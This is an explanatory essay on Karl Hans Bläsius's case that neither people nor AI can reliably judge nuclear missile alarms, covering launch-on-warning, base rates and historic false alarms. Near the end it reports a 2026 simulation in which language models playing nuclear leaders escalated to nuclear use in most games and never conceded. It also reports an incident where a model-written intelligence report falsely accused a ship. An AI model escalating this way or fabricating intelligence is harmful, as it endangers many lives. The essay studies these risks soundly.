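# Karl Hans Bläsius on AI, early-warning systems and accidental nuclear war

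## Who Bläsius is and how nuclear early warning works

Karl Hans Bläsius is a German computer scientist who has written since the 1980s about errors in the computer systems that warn of nuclear attack. He argues that neither people nor machines can reliably judge such a warning in the few minutes available, because the data behind it are uncertain, vague and incomplete. He therefore believes that no state should plan to fire nuclear weapons in response to a warning, whoever makes the decision, and that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot make such a plan safe.

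Bläsius and Siekmann (2021) say in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* ("AI in military early-warning systems") that in case of doubt one cannot assume that either people or machines will make the better decision. They object to the policy that forces people or machines to decide so fast.

### His work on the subject

Bläsius has done AI research since 1981, first in Karlsruhe and then in Kaiserslautern with Jörg Siekmann, who later helped to found the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. He was professor of computer science at Trier University of Applied Sciences from 1990 to 2017 and still teaches there. He has also worked in industry. These details come from Marischka (2026), *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* ("Probabilities permanently above zero"), a review of Bläsius's latest book. His specialities were logic, functional programming and document analysis,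 which belong mostly to symbolic AI, the older tradition in which programmers write explicit rules and knowledge. Marischka notes that the book explains this tradition like a good textbook but refers readers to other sources for how neural networks work. This gap probably matters less than it seems to, because the main argument concerns the quality of the input data, which is the same for every method. It would matter more for a claim about how far newer systems have improved.

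His interest in warning systems dates from 1983, and others in his field shared it. In 1984, German computer scientists founded FIfF, an association of computing professionals for peace and social responsibility. A main reason, according to its journal, FIfF-Kommunikation (2021), was the prospect of automatic early-warning systems in Europe. Many specialists feared that short warning times and the obvious unreliability of large software systems would together cause an accidental nuclear war.

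The first article followed in 1987, when Bläsius and Siekmann published *Computergestützte Frühwarn- und Entscheidungssysteme* ("Computer-aided early-warning and decision systems") in the journal *Informatik-Spektrum*. They returned to the subject around 2019 with short pieces for a German public-sector newspaper. By then they saw a new arms race in hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre), space weapons, cyberwar and AI. In *Unintended nuclear war*, in February 2021, they asked whether AI-based decisions could be useful in early-warning systems and whether they would make those systems safer against false alarms (reports of an attack when there is none). The longer paper on military early-warning systems came out at the end of that year.

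Bläsius also founded an initiative called "Atomkrieg aus Versehen" ("accidental nuclear war"), meaning nuclear war that a state starts because it wrongly believes it is under attack. (The 2021 paper calls him co-initiator of the initiative's website. Common Dreams' author page, *Karl Hans Bläsius*, calls him the founder and credits him with a second site on the consequences of AI.) Through the initiative he found allies outside computing, among them Michael Staack, who teaches international relations, and Reiner Schwalb, a retired brigadier general who served as German defence attaché in Moscow. With them he edited a seven-chapter volume, Bläsius, Schwalb and Staack (2022), *Künstliche Intelligenz und nukleare Bedrohungen* ("Artificial intelligence and nuclear threats"). Springer published his own book, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* ("Artificial intelligence and war"), in February 2026.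 It also covers cyberwar and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### From a sensor signal to a head of state

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to those who decide on a response. Its sensors include radar, satellites carrying several kinds of instrument, and listening devices at sea that pick up the movement of submarines and ships, according to *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, published by bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation. Satellites can detect the infrared heat of a missile launch, and radars can then follow the missile in flight.

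Computers use these signals to classify each flying object and work out its speed, altitude and direction. Bläsius and Siekmann fully accept that machines must do this part, because the missiles are too fast for people to manage it unaided. They add that it makes no difference whether the software is called AI.

A crew then looks at the result. The crew can check whether the equipment is working and whether other sensors agree, but it also uses context knowledge, which is what its members know beyond the sensor data, such as the political situation and the adversary's likely intentions. In 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov relied on context knowledge when he treated a report of five American missiles as false, because an attack with so few seemed unlikely to him.

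If the crew does not dismiss the alarm, it passes through further levels, and officials meet to assess it along the way. Chatham House, the London policy institute, writes that if Petrov had reported the alarm as real, his superiors could have issued a preliminary command, which would have unlocked the chain of command and made it ready for a launch order. So preparations can begin before any head of state has made a decision. American forces made some preparations of this kind in 1979, when a false alarm put bombers and missiles on full alert and sent the emergency command post into the air, as Kimball (2019) recounts in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*.

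The power to authorise the use of nuclear weapons is held differently in different states. Saalman (2026) describes three arrangements in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In the United States, the president alone can authorise their use, with advice from the secretary of defense and senior commanders. In India, a political council led by the prime minister holds that power. In China, the Central Military Commission holds it, and according to one American analysis, an order would probably go from the commission to the launch units without passing through the joint command between them.

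The decision time is the period between the first usable report of an attack and the last moment at which the state could still fire before the missiles land. Everything after the report has to fit into this period, which Bläsius and Siekmann describe as "a few minutes".

### Why a state might fire before the missiles land

The hurry is puzzling at first sight, because the large nuclear powers have a second-strike capability, meaning they can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Bläsius likes to sum up the consequence with the slogan that whoever shoots first dies second. A state in this position gains nothing by striking first. It also does not need to rely on its sensors, because it can wait to see whether anything explodes.

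Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons in response to a report of an attack, before the reported missiles land. According to Bläsius and Siekmann, states built early-warning systems so that they could do this if an attack threatened their ability to retaliate. An attack might destroy missiles in their silos, but it might also leave a state unable to communicate with its forces. Around 1960 the United States set off a series of nuclear explosions at high altitude, and each one disrupted radio communications. Canadian Pugwash Group's *No launch on warning* gives this as a further reason for adopting launch on warning, since an electromagnetic pulse might leave a state with intact weapons and no way to order their use. Officials and planners were already discussing in 1960 whether it was right to risk launching on a false warning.

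Newer technology has revived the worry about whether nuclear forces would survive an attack. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that raises the concern that AI-aided reconnaissance would expose mobile missile launchers, and a 2024 report from an American weapons laboratory that raises similar concerns about submarines. The Chinese report discusses stronger silos and deception, and the American report suggests looking at missiles that move by road. Neither proposes launching earlier. This supports Bläsius's case because it shows that a state with doubts about its second strike can spend money on measures other than launching faster. Such measures take years, though, so they can't help a leader who is already facing an alarm.

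That leader is the subject of Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022), in *The Risk of Accidental Nuclear War and the War in Ukraine*, which they wrote four days after the Russian invasion. They ask why a head of state who could afford to wait might still fire, and they find four possible reasons:

- Striking back at once is easier and more effective than doing so after a nuclear attack.
- Someone who already expects an attack will more readily believe the alarm.
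- The country may be in such danger that its leader is considering nuclear weapons anyway.
- The leader may want to give the order in person, and may be in no position to do so afterwards.

A leader could be tempted to strike immediately even in a quiet year, because it is easier or because they want to give the order themselves. Expecting an attack or fearing for the country's existence belongs to a crisis, when the authors think a false alarm is most dangerous. They present all of these motives as possibilities. They grant that holding back would match current principles and expectations, and they name no leader who has reasoned this way. But they argue that nobody can guarantee restraint in wartime, and for a risk of this size that seems enough to make the question serious.

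### Where AI enters, and what states disclose

AI can do three different jobs in this chain: classify sensor signals, advise the people who assess an alarm, or order a launch. People often fail to distinguish these jobs in public debate, although a state may welcome one and forbid another.

**Classifying signals** is the least controversial job and the one with the most public information. US warning systems are already semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the output, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi does not assume it will work, and writes "if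 successful" about it. Agahi adds that a program could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or search sensor readings for odd patterns that point to a broken instrument. Either might remove some false alarms before anyone had to worry about them.

The evidence for China is more indirect. A government white paper of November 2025 lists strategic early warning among the capabilities the country is building. Saalman also reports AI in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, but her survey of such systems relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports.

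US plans for AI are moving fastest in **advising decision-makers**. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that much of the adoption had yet to happen.

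A more concrete project surfaced in September 2026. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon wants AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. A Ukrainian summary of his article, InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), gives the specification. The planned Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine would combine radar data, satellite images, live video and intelligence reports, some of them secret, into one constantly updated picture. It would issue warnings with a stated level of confidence within five seconds of receiving new data, and preferably within two. The Pentagon wants it to support everything from an analyst's work to automated command processes. The specification describes a missile-defence tool and doesn't link it to the decision to launch nuclear weapons. However, Agahi discusses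 the project as part of the modernisation of nuclear command, and people assessing a nuclear alarm would want a combined picture of incoming missiles.

Programs outside the early-warning system can also influence how officials assess an alarm. Bläsius and Siekmann point to Preview, a project the German armed forces began in 2018 to predict crises and wars from large collections of data. They know of no link between it and nuclear early warning. But officials might have such a program at hand, and if it were forecasting war when an alarm came, they would find the alarm easier to believe.

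**Ordering a launch** is the job that governments have at least partly ruled out for AI. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, and Cotton repeated the promise in his 2025 testimony. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official positions have since become less clear. China's 2025 white paper again calls for human control of "relevant weapons systems", without naming nuclear ones, and the United States released no nuclear posture review in 2025. Indian officials, in Saalman's experience, decline to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. Her survey does not cover Russia.

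The best-known automated launch system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter. In his 2026 book, as Marischka quotes it, Bläsius writes that the system was developed in the 1980s and could "allegedly" carry out a massive retaliatory strike under certain conditions, automatically and without human control. His caution is fair. If the account is right, a state automated the launch decision, the gravest of the three jobs, decades before modern machine learning, so a ban on AI in launch decisions would have to cover much simpler systems too.

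American military researchers have called for a "dead hand" of their own, according to Neue Entspannungspolitik's *Dokumentation des SWR*, a notice for a German television documentary that featured Bläsius. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, examine how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. By contrast, members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to deny federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. According to Marischka, Bläsius doubts that such political will can last permanently.

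Much of the information needed to judge these assurances is secret. Bläsius and Siekmann write that false alarms happen regularly and that the public normally never hears of them, so outsiders cannot work out how often a warning system errs or whether new software has helped. Saalman notes that governments also reveal too little about their command systems for anyone to tell at which stages the promised human control would apply. The American formula does at least mention "informing" the president as well as carrying out the order, but an officer who passes on a machine's summary without time to check it is also in the loop.

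## Why Bläsius thinks no system can judge an alarm reliably

Since outsiders cannot count the errors of warning systems, Bläsius argues mostly from the kind of information those systems have to work with. His argument is spread over several papers, and it comes down to five premises:

1. The data behind an alarm are uncertain, vague and incomplete.
2. Any conclusion from such data holds only with some probability, whether a person or a machine draws it.
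3. Judging an alarm also takes context knowledge, which has the same defects.
4. A machine's result may rest on hundreds of features. Nobody can check that many in a few minutes, so the crew can only believe it.
5. Engineers can test the whole system only in simulation, and nobody can undo a mistaken launch.

Bläsius concludes that neither people nor machines can judge an alarm without error in the time available. His premises are fairly modest individually. The strength of the argument depends on how much error they imply, because a conclusion can hold "only with some probability" and still be right 999,999 times in a million.

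### What is wrong with the data

Bläsius and Siekmann explain the defects with everyday rules. They start with a rule that has no defects: if x is a child of y, and y is a child of z, then x is a grandchild of z. Anyone who applies this rule to true facts gets a true answer.

An uncertain rule has exceptions. For example, the owner of a car is usually the person who uses it, but the owner's daughter may be driving, or the owner may be a company. A vague rule contains words with no sharp boundary, such as "heavy" in "a heavy car needs a lot of fuel", so a program might give the statement a value anywhere between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The brightness and size of a sensor signal are vague in the same way. When information is incomplete, people and programs have to assume the normal case, for example that a bird can fly, unless they learn that it is an ostrich.

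The ostrich and the company car pose largely the same problem, but a program can handle them differently. It can attach a probability to the rule about cars and calculate with it. With the bird, it can assume the typical case and withdraw the conclusion if something contradicts it. But Bläsius and Siekmann point out that the program cannot detect a false conclusion as long as nothing contradicts it. This matters a great deal for a warning system, because a false alarm may fit everything else the system has recorded.

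A second sensor would normally provide evidence against a false alarm. Bläsius and Siekmann doubt that a state can rely on this, because steerable missiles may evade some sensors and electronic warfare equipment may hide an attacker from others. A satellite alarm could therefore be real even if radar detects nothing. They also expect the uncertainty to grow as drones, satellites and burning space debris produce more signals that are hard to interpret. This prediction seems less well supported, since states will also have more sensors, which can reduce uncertainty as well as add to it.

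### Context knowledge has the same defects

When the sensor data are inconclusive, a crew relies on its knowledge of the context, as Petrov did in 1983. According to Bläsius and Siekmann, this leaves the designers of an automated system with two bad options. If the system ignores the political situation, every false alarm is dangerous, even in peacetime, because the program cannot recognize that an attack would make no sense. If the designers include political information, the program also has to rely on material that is just as uncertain, vague and incomplete as the sensor data.

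An incident from spring 2026 shows how bad that information can be. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report. The intelligence report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The case did not involve an early-warning system, but officials who had read such a report would have had one more reason to believe a missile alarm in the same week.

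An enemy could also plant false context. bidt mentions deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, which an enemy could use to impersonate a superior in the conference that assesses an alarm.

### Why nobody can check the result in time

The fourth premise is that the crew can't check a machine's result in time. Bläsius and Siekmann write that automatic recognition often uses hundreds of features and usually can't give simple, understandable reasons for its result. Even if the system listed its features, nobody could go through them in a few minutes. Peace Magazine's *AI and War* (2024) makes much the same argument and quotes the German security writers Lahl and Varwick, who say that the human role under such time pressure shrinks to "pseudo-control". More information may make the problem worse. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start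 a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems can overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

The premise that an officer "can only believe" the machine's result is a little too strong. An officer can't confirm the result within minutes, but may still be able to reject it, because a single fact from outside the machine can be enough. Petrov needed only the number of missiles. The premise holds only when the officer has no such fact, which must be common but isn't always the case.

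The fifth premise explains why Bläsius does not expect practice to make warning systems reliable. He compares them with self-driving cars. An early Tesla system mistook a truck's tarpaulin for open road and caused a serious accident, and engineers then improved the classification. The losses from such an error are limited, but a similar error with nuclear weapons could leave no chance to improve the system afterwards. Warning systems get some real practice because other countries test missiles and launch satellites every year. But nobody can rehearse a mass attack outside a simulation, and a simulation includes only the sources of confusion that its programmers thought of.

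*When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, an opinion piece published in October 2026 on Common Dreams, the American news site that hosts Bläsius's author page, raises the same worry about speed. It calls on policymakers to specify which decisions machines must not make, because machines accelerate military processes.

### How an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms

In his 2026 book, Bläsius describes a conflict between two measures of a classifier, recall and precision. Marischka singles out this conflict as especially relevant to military uses. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its reported cases that are real. A classifier typically gives each case a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as a hit. With a lower threshold, the classifier finds more of the real cases but also reports more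 false ones.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a warning system's sensors record 1,000 ambiguous events a year, and the system mistakes 1 in 10,000 of them for an attack. That makes one false alarm every ten years on average. Suppose the system would also detect 99% of real attacks. Even with a detector this accurate, whether people should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was in the first place.

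| Invented figures | Quiet year | Crisis year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a real attack in the year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected false alarms | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected true alarms | 0.00099 | 0.099 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1% | about 50% |

In the quiet year, about 99 alarms in 100 are false, although the system hardly ever makes a mistake. Real attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

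A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real attacks. Suppose it cuts the error rate to 1 in 100,000 and lowers recall to 90%. In the quiet year, only about 1 alarm in 12 would then be real, and the system would miss one attack in ten. A state that trusts its second-strike capability could accept those misses, but a state that plans to launch on warning couldn't, so it has a reason to set the threshold low and accept more false alarms. This link between the policy and the error rate is probably an important part of the case against launch on warning.

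The best reply to Bläsius is probably to add a second sensor. If an alarm requires both sensors to report an attack, and each has the original error rate and errs independently, a false alarm will occur only once in 100 million ambiguous events. About 99% of alarms would then be real, even in the quiet year. But this result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If just 1 false reading in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, the share of real alarms falls to about half. Such a cause could be a fault in shared software or a training exercise that someone mistakes for a real attack.

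The crisis column shows why Bläsius fears alarms in a crisis most. It is rational for officials to believe an alarm more readily in a crisis, because an attack is more likely then. But half the alarms in the example are still false, and the judgement depends on the prior chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. If officials believe that chance is 1 in 10 when it is really 1 in 1,000, they will think an alarm is as likely to be real as false when it is almost certainly false.

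Coincidences make alarms even harder to judge. According to Bläsius and Siekmann, people who assess an alarm look for causes, and may take it for real if they find a plausible link to some other event. Suppose officials in the crisis-year example, who put the chance of an attack at 50%, learn of a second incident that they think is ten times more likely if an attack is under way. Their estimate should rise to about 91%. But if such incidents happen all the time in a crisis, with or without an attack, the estimate should hardly change. Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022), in *Atomkriegsrisiko aus Versehen und Ukraine-Krieg*, the German version of their paper on the war in Ukraine, give cyberattacks as an example. Victims usually can't establish who carried one out, so they will tend to blame the state they are already in conflict with.

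Something similar happened in November 1956, during the Suez crisis. American commanders received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, a large force of Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and Soviet warships on the move. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly worried that all this might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The aircraft over Turkey were a flight of swans. The fighters, far fewer than reported, were a routine escort for the Syrian president. Mechanical trouble had brought down the bomber, and the warships were on a scheduled exercise.

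### The false alarms he cites

Bläsius and Siekmann argue that false alarms continue. They cite flocks of birds on radar, light effects from the moon or sun, and two recent alerts, in Hawaii in 2018 and at the American air base at Ramstein, Germany, in 2020. These examples support different parts of the argument, some better than others.

Birds can cause a false report, as swans did in 1956, though that report concerned aircraft and came before missile-warning radars.

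The moon did cause a famous alarm, by reflecting a radar's own signal rather than light. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) recounts that on 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, attributes the warning to "echoes from the moon". The crew decided that the alarm was false, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. A figure like 99.9% can describe how well a signal matches the pattern of an attack, but not how likely an attack was that day. The Pentagon's planned threat-assessment program would attach a confidence level to each warning, and its users will need to know which of these that level measures.

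In Hawaii, a worker at the state's emergency management agency mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the islands. The headline of the news report that Bläsius and Siekmann cite describes the warning as deliberate, not an operating error. No sensor had reported a missile, so the case does not illustrate the problem of uncertain sensor data, but it shows that people can cause a false alarm without a faulty machine.

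Ramstein fits the argument better. The CNN report they cite links the alert to a Russian missile drill, so there was a real launch and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. In a more serious case of the same type in 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a missile from an American submarine. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* gives this as an example of accurate but ambiguous sensor data. Better sensors would not necessarily have helped in either case, because the missing information was the purpose of the launch.

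The examples show that false alarms have continued and that their causes vary, but they are weak evidence of how often alarms occur. Bläsius and Siekmann note that the two recent ones became public only because they were sent to many people by mistake. Such alerts may be quite unlike the ones that stay inside the system.

### Whether an accident must happen eventually

The book goes further than the papers. In a sentence that Marischka quotes at the start of his review, Bläsius writes that if the probability of an event is permanently above zero, the event is certain to happen, and the only question is when.

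This is true for a constant risk. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of at least one occurrence in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. A risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of at least one occurrence over a century.

But a risk can stay above zero forever without making the event certain. Suppose it starts at 1% and halves every year. It never reaches zero, but the yearly risks add up to no more than about 2%, so the event will most likely never happen. The claim needs a further assumption, and it is enough to assume that the risk always stays above some fixed level, however low.

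Bläsius could correctly reply that nuclear risk shows no sign of halving every year. He thinks it is rising. Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb also warn against taking comfort from past luck. They compare Russia's nuclear alert of 2022, which followed one in 2014, to a risky manoeuvre in traffic. A driver who gets away with it may take bigger risks until there is a serious accident.

Even so, "the only question is when" leaves out most of what a government would want to know. Cutting a constant risk from 1% a year to 0.1% lowers the chance of a war within a century from 63% to about 10%, yet by the book's reasoning war is certain in both cases. The sentence is a good argument against accepting any level of risk forever, but judging how urgent the danger is requires an estimate of the yearly risk.

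### Whether the argument carries over to neural networks

Marischka reviewed the book in June 2026 for Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a German group that opposes militarisation. He praises its almost mathematical clarity and its sober view of how conflicts escalate. He also finds that it sometimes seems stuck in the 1980s, relies mostly on older men of high military or academic rank, and says little about the power of the companies that build AI. He notes that armed forces now deal with classification thresholds almost daily, for example in attack drones that lose radio contact and must either dive at a supposed target or destroy themselves. The book's discussion of recall and precision barely covers this.

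Marischka's most relevant criticism is that the book does not explain how neural networks work. These programs, which dominate AI today, learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Marischka thinks Bläsius was probably right not to attempt an explanation. But the examples of the car and the ostrich come from rule-based AI, so it is fair to ask whether the premises also hold for neural networks.

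The premises about data still hold. A network can't recover what the sensors never recorded, and its output is also probabilistic. Stadelmann (2026), in *Lernen in komplexen Systemen* ("Learning in complex systems"), describes modern systems as producing the most likely prediction given their training data. He adds that on average they match or beat people, but make errors that look nonsensical to a human. Their average performance counts against Bläsius, because a network may well get more out of the same signals than hand-written rules did, and make fewer mistakes. But a crew will find it harder to anticipate mistakes that no person would make, which supports his argument.

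The premise about checking probably becomes stronger. Peace Magazine calls the decisions of neural networks incomprehensible, and a briefing for the Austrian Parliament lists this black-box problem among the weaknesses of military AI. Unlike older classifiers, language models can write out reasons in plain English, but those reasons can still be wrong, and the officer has the same few minutes to find that out.

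Learning from examples also creates a problem that was less serious with hand-written rules. The Austrian briefing warns that badly chosen training examples can lead to wrong decisions, and Bläsius and Siekmann say that nobody can foresee how the choice will affect a particular alarm. There are no real examples of a nuclear attack on a modern state. Developers can train a network on missile tests and simulated attacks and measure how rarely it mistakes a satellite launch for a missile, but they can't measure how often it would detect a real nuclear attack.

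## Whether AI makes a false alarm more dangerous

Nobody can test a warning system against a real nuclear attack, so Bläsius compares people and machines using past incidents in which someone had to decide quickly whether a threat was real. In 1960 and 1983, people rejected false alarms about nuclear missiles. He thinks a machine might have done better than the Iranian air-defence crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020.

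### What a machine would have done in 1960, 1983 and 2020

The officers who dismissed the Thule radar's warning in 1960 knew that Khrushchev was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. (Bläsius has described the trip as a state visit, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) Programmers at the time were unlikely to build a check on the Soviet leader's travels into a radar. A present-day language model with access to the news could easily make the connection, so the case is weaker evidence for human judgement than it used to be.

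Petrov refused to report the warning, even though regulations required him to and the satellite had passed a check of its functions. Bläsius and Siekmann say he refused partly because the warning showed so few missiles, and partly because he hoped the alarm was false and did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for Chatham House, adds that he also refused because he knew the system was new and relatively untested. The system had mistaken unusual sunlight on clouds for missiles.

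A programmer could write a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, or make a program discount readings from a new satellite. It is much harder to say what in a program would correspond to Petrov's dread of killing millions by mistake. A deliberate bias against reporting attacks might come close, but it would also make the system miss more real attacks.

Bläsius has become more careful about what a machine would have done in Petrov's place. Early in 2021, he and Siekmann wrote that an AI system would have rated the attack as more likely to be real and would have started the counterattack. By the end of that year, they wrote only that a machine would "possibly" have done so. The later version is easier to defend, because the outcome depends on both how the machine interprets the signals and how much authority a government gives it. The Soviet computers did report the launches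 as real. But a report from Petrov would have gone to his superiors, so Bläsius and Siekmann's claim that his decision alone prevented a nuclear war is also uncertain.

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq, an air-defence crew near Tehran mistook Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 for an attacking cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Bläsius and Siekmann believe that the crew gave too much weight to the political context because it was expecting an American attack. They think the size of the radar signal would probably have counted against a cruise missile, and that a machine might also have had time to check flight plans.

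Iran's investigation makes this less clear. It found that the crew had moved its unit without realigning the radar, which put the direction readings out by 107 degrees. A program using the same radar would have received the same wrong heading, though it might still have noticed the size of the signal. The airliner had also taken off almost an hour late, so the program would have needed live data from air traffic control as well as a timetable. After failing to reach its command centre, the crew fired without the approval that its procedures required. A simple lock on the launcher would have prevented this without AI.

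Bläsius and Siekmann mention that the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks before Petrov correctly rejected the false alarm. The shootdown is another example of human error, because Soviet officers took a passenger plane for an intruder.

These cases are a biased sample, because if officials had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. The nuclear incidents on record are therefore almost bound to be ones that people handled well enough. Mistaken airliner shootdowns can be studied afterwards, and they show people under pressure making the mistake that Bläsius fears. The 2020 case is therefore probably more informative about human reliability than the famous successes, even though it involved no nuclear weapons.

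Bläsius and Siekmann concluded in 2021 that a machine can use far more data than a person in the same time, but that people certainly still had the better judgement. A human decision may depend on who is on duty and their state of mind, while a machine's may depend on which features its programmers chose or which examples it learned from. I would add that an officer's lapse in judgement affects one shift, but a flaw in a program affects every shift until somebody finds it.

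### The case for giving machines more of the work

Messmer sees a benefit in using AI for early warning because it can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more of the data. This could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Suppose officials have ten minutes, and a crew needs four of them to work out what the sensors have detected. If software did that in seconds, the officials would have nearly four more minutes to telephone the other government or wait for a reading from a second radar.

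She shares Bläsius's worry that operators could not check a neural network's answer in time, and adds that there is little data from nuclear crises. A system trained on data from other kinds of crisis is therefore more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. Even years of good performance in peacetime would be weak evidence that it would work in a nuclear crisis.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, went much further in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that new weapons were leaving the United States too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and give the order. They proposed that the country consider an AI-based system, with responses chosen in advance, that could do all three fast enough.

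The reasoning behind their proposal is serious. If an enemy believes it can kill the president before any order goes out, a slow human process may tempt it to attack, and a guaranteed response removes that temptation. In the podcast episode *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026) discuss the related idea that automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible. An automatic response might even reduce the pressure on a leader during an alarm, because retaliation would no longer depend on the leader acting before the missiles land.

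That last benefit depends on what triggers the system. If only nuclear explosions on the country's own territory can trigger it, a satellite's false missile warning caused by sunlight won't set it off. But a system triggered by a warning would turn a convincing false alarm directly into a nuclear strike. The threat is credible partly because the system removes people like Petrov, who might refuse to carry it out.

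### How AI could contribute without launching anything

Singer (2026), a political scientist who writes on the future of war, thinks this debate receives too much attention. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, he argues that no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to do so. Militaries want AI for finding targets that move and hide, while nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

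Singer considers arms races, misperception and faster weapons more likely dangers. On misperception, he writes that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to such images and spread them online. He also notes that civilian language models are trained largely on the open internet, which prepares them poorly for use in war.

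His case against automated launch is persuasive for most governments at most times, although the Soviet Perimeter system is an exception and published requests would not reveal a secret programme. But it does not refute Bläsius's main argument. Bläsius objects to launch on warning even when a human gives the order, and a false picture of the world is one of the things he fears most.

Slovic and Lin describe how this could happen with today's systems if AI gives leaders more information than they can absorb, some of it false or stripped of its context. AI would not need to launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm. They imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official has to guess what the movement means.

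Their evidence comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about a winnable but costly ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and spare American troops. The strike was supported by 31.6% of participants who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of those who read that it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%. But support for using one or the other rose to 40%, as 100,000 deaths now looked moderate next to 2 million.

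The experiment gave participants explicit casualty figures and involved no AI. It therefore supports the narrow claim that accurate information does not guarantee a sound decision, and that the available options can change what people choose. It does not show how people respond to an alarm, because the participants were members of the public considering a deliberate first strike, with no sign of incoming missiles and no time pressure.

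### What the simulations found

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, provides the fullest recent evidence on how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

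In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, the players escalated to threatening strategic nuclear strikes. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The models reached for the nuclear trigger at least once in 95% of Payne's games. Singer repeats a popular summary that they did so 95% of the time, which is misleading because the figure counts games, not decisions. He also accepts the claim in a newspaper headline that the models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Payne had no human players to compare them with, but he cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

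Two of Payne's findings bear on accidental nuclear war, and the first concerns deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a fixed end, where a player who was behind faced certain defeat. A leader who must fire before incoming missiles land also faces a deadline, so a model that seems restrained in ordinary tests might give much more aggressive advice during an alarm. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other details. The deadlines also limited the number of turns rather than the time to think.

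The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was unintended. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less aggressive action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

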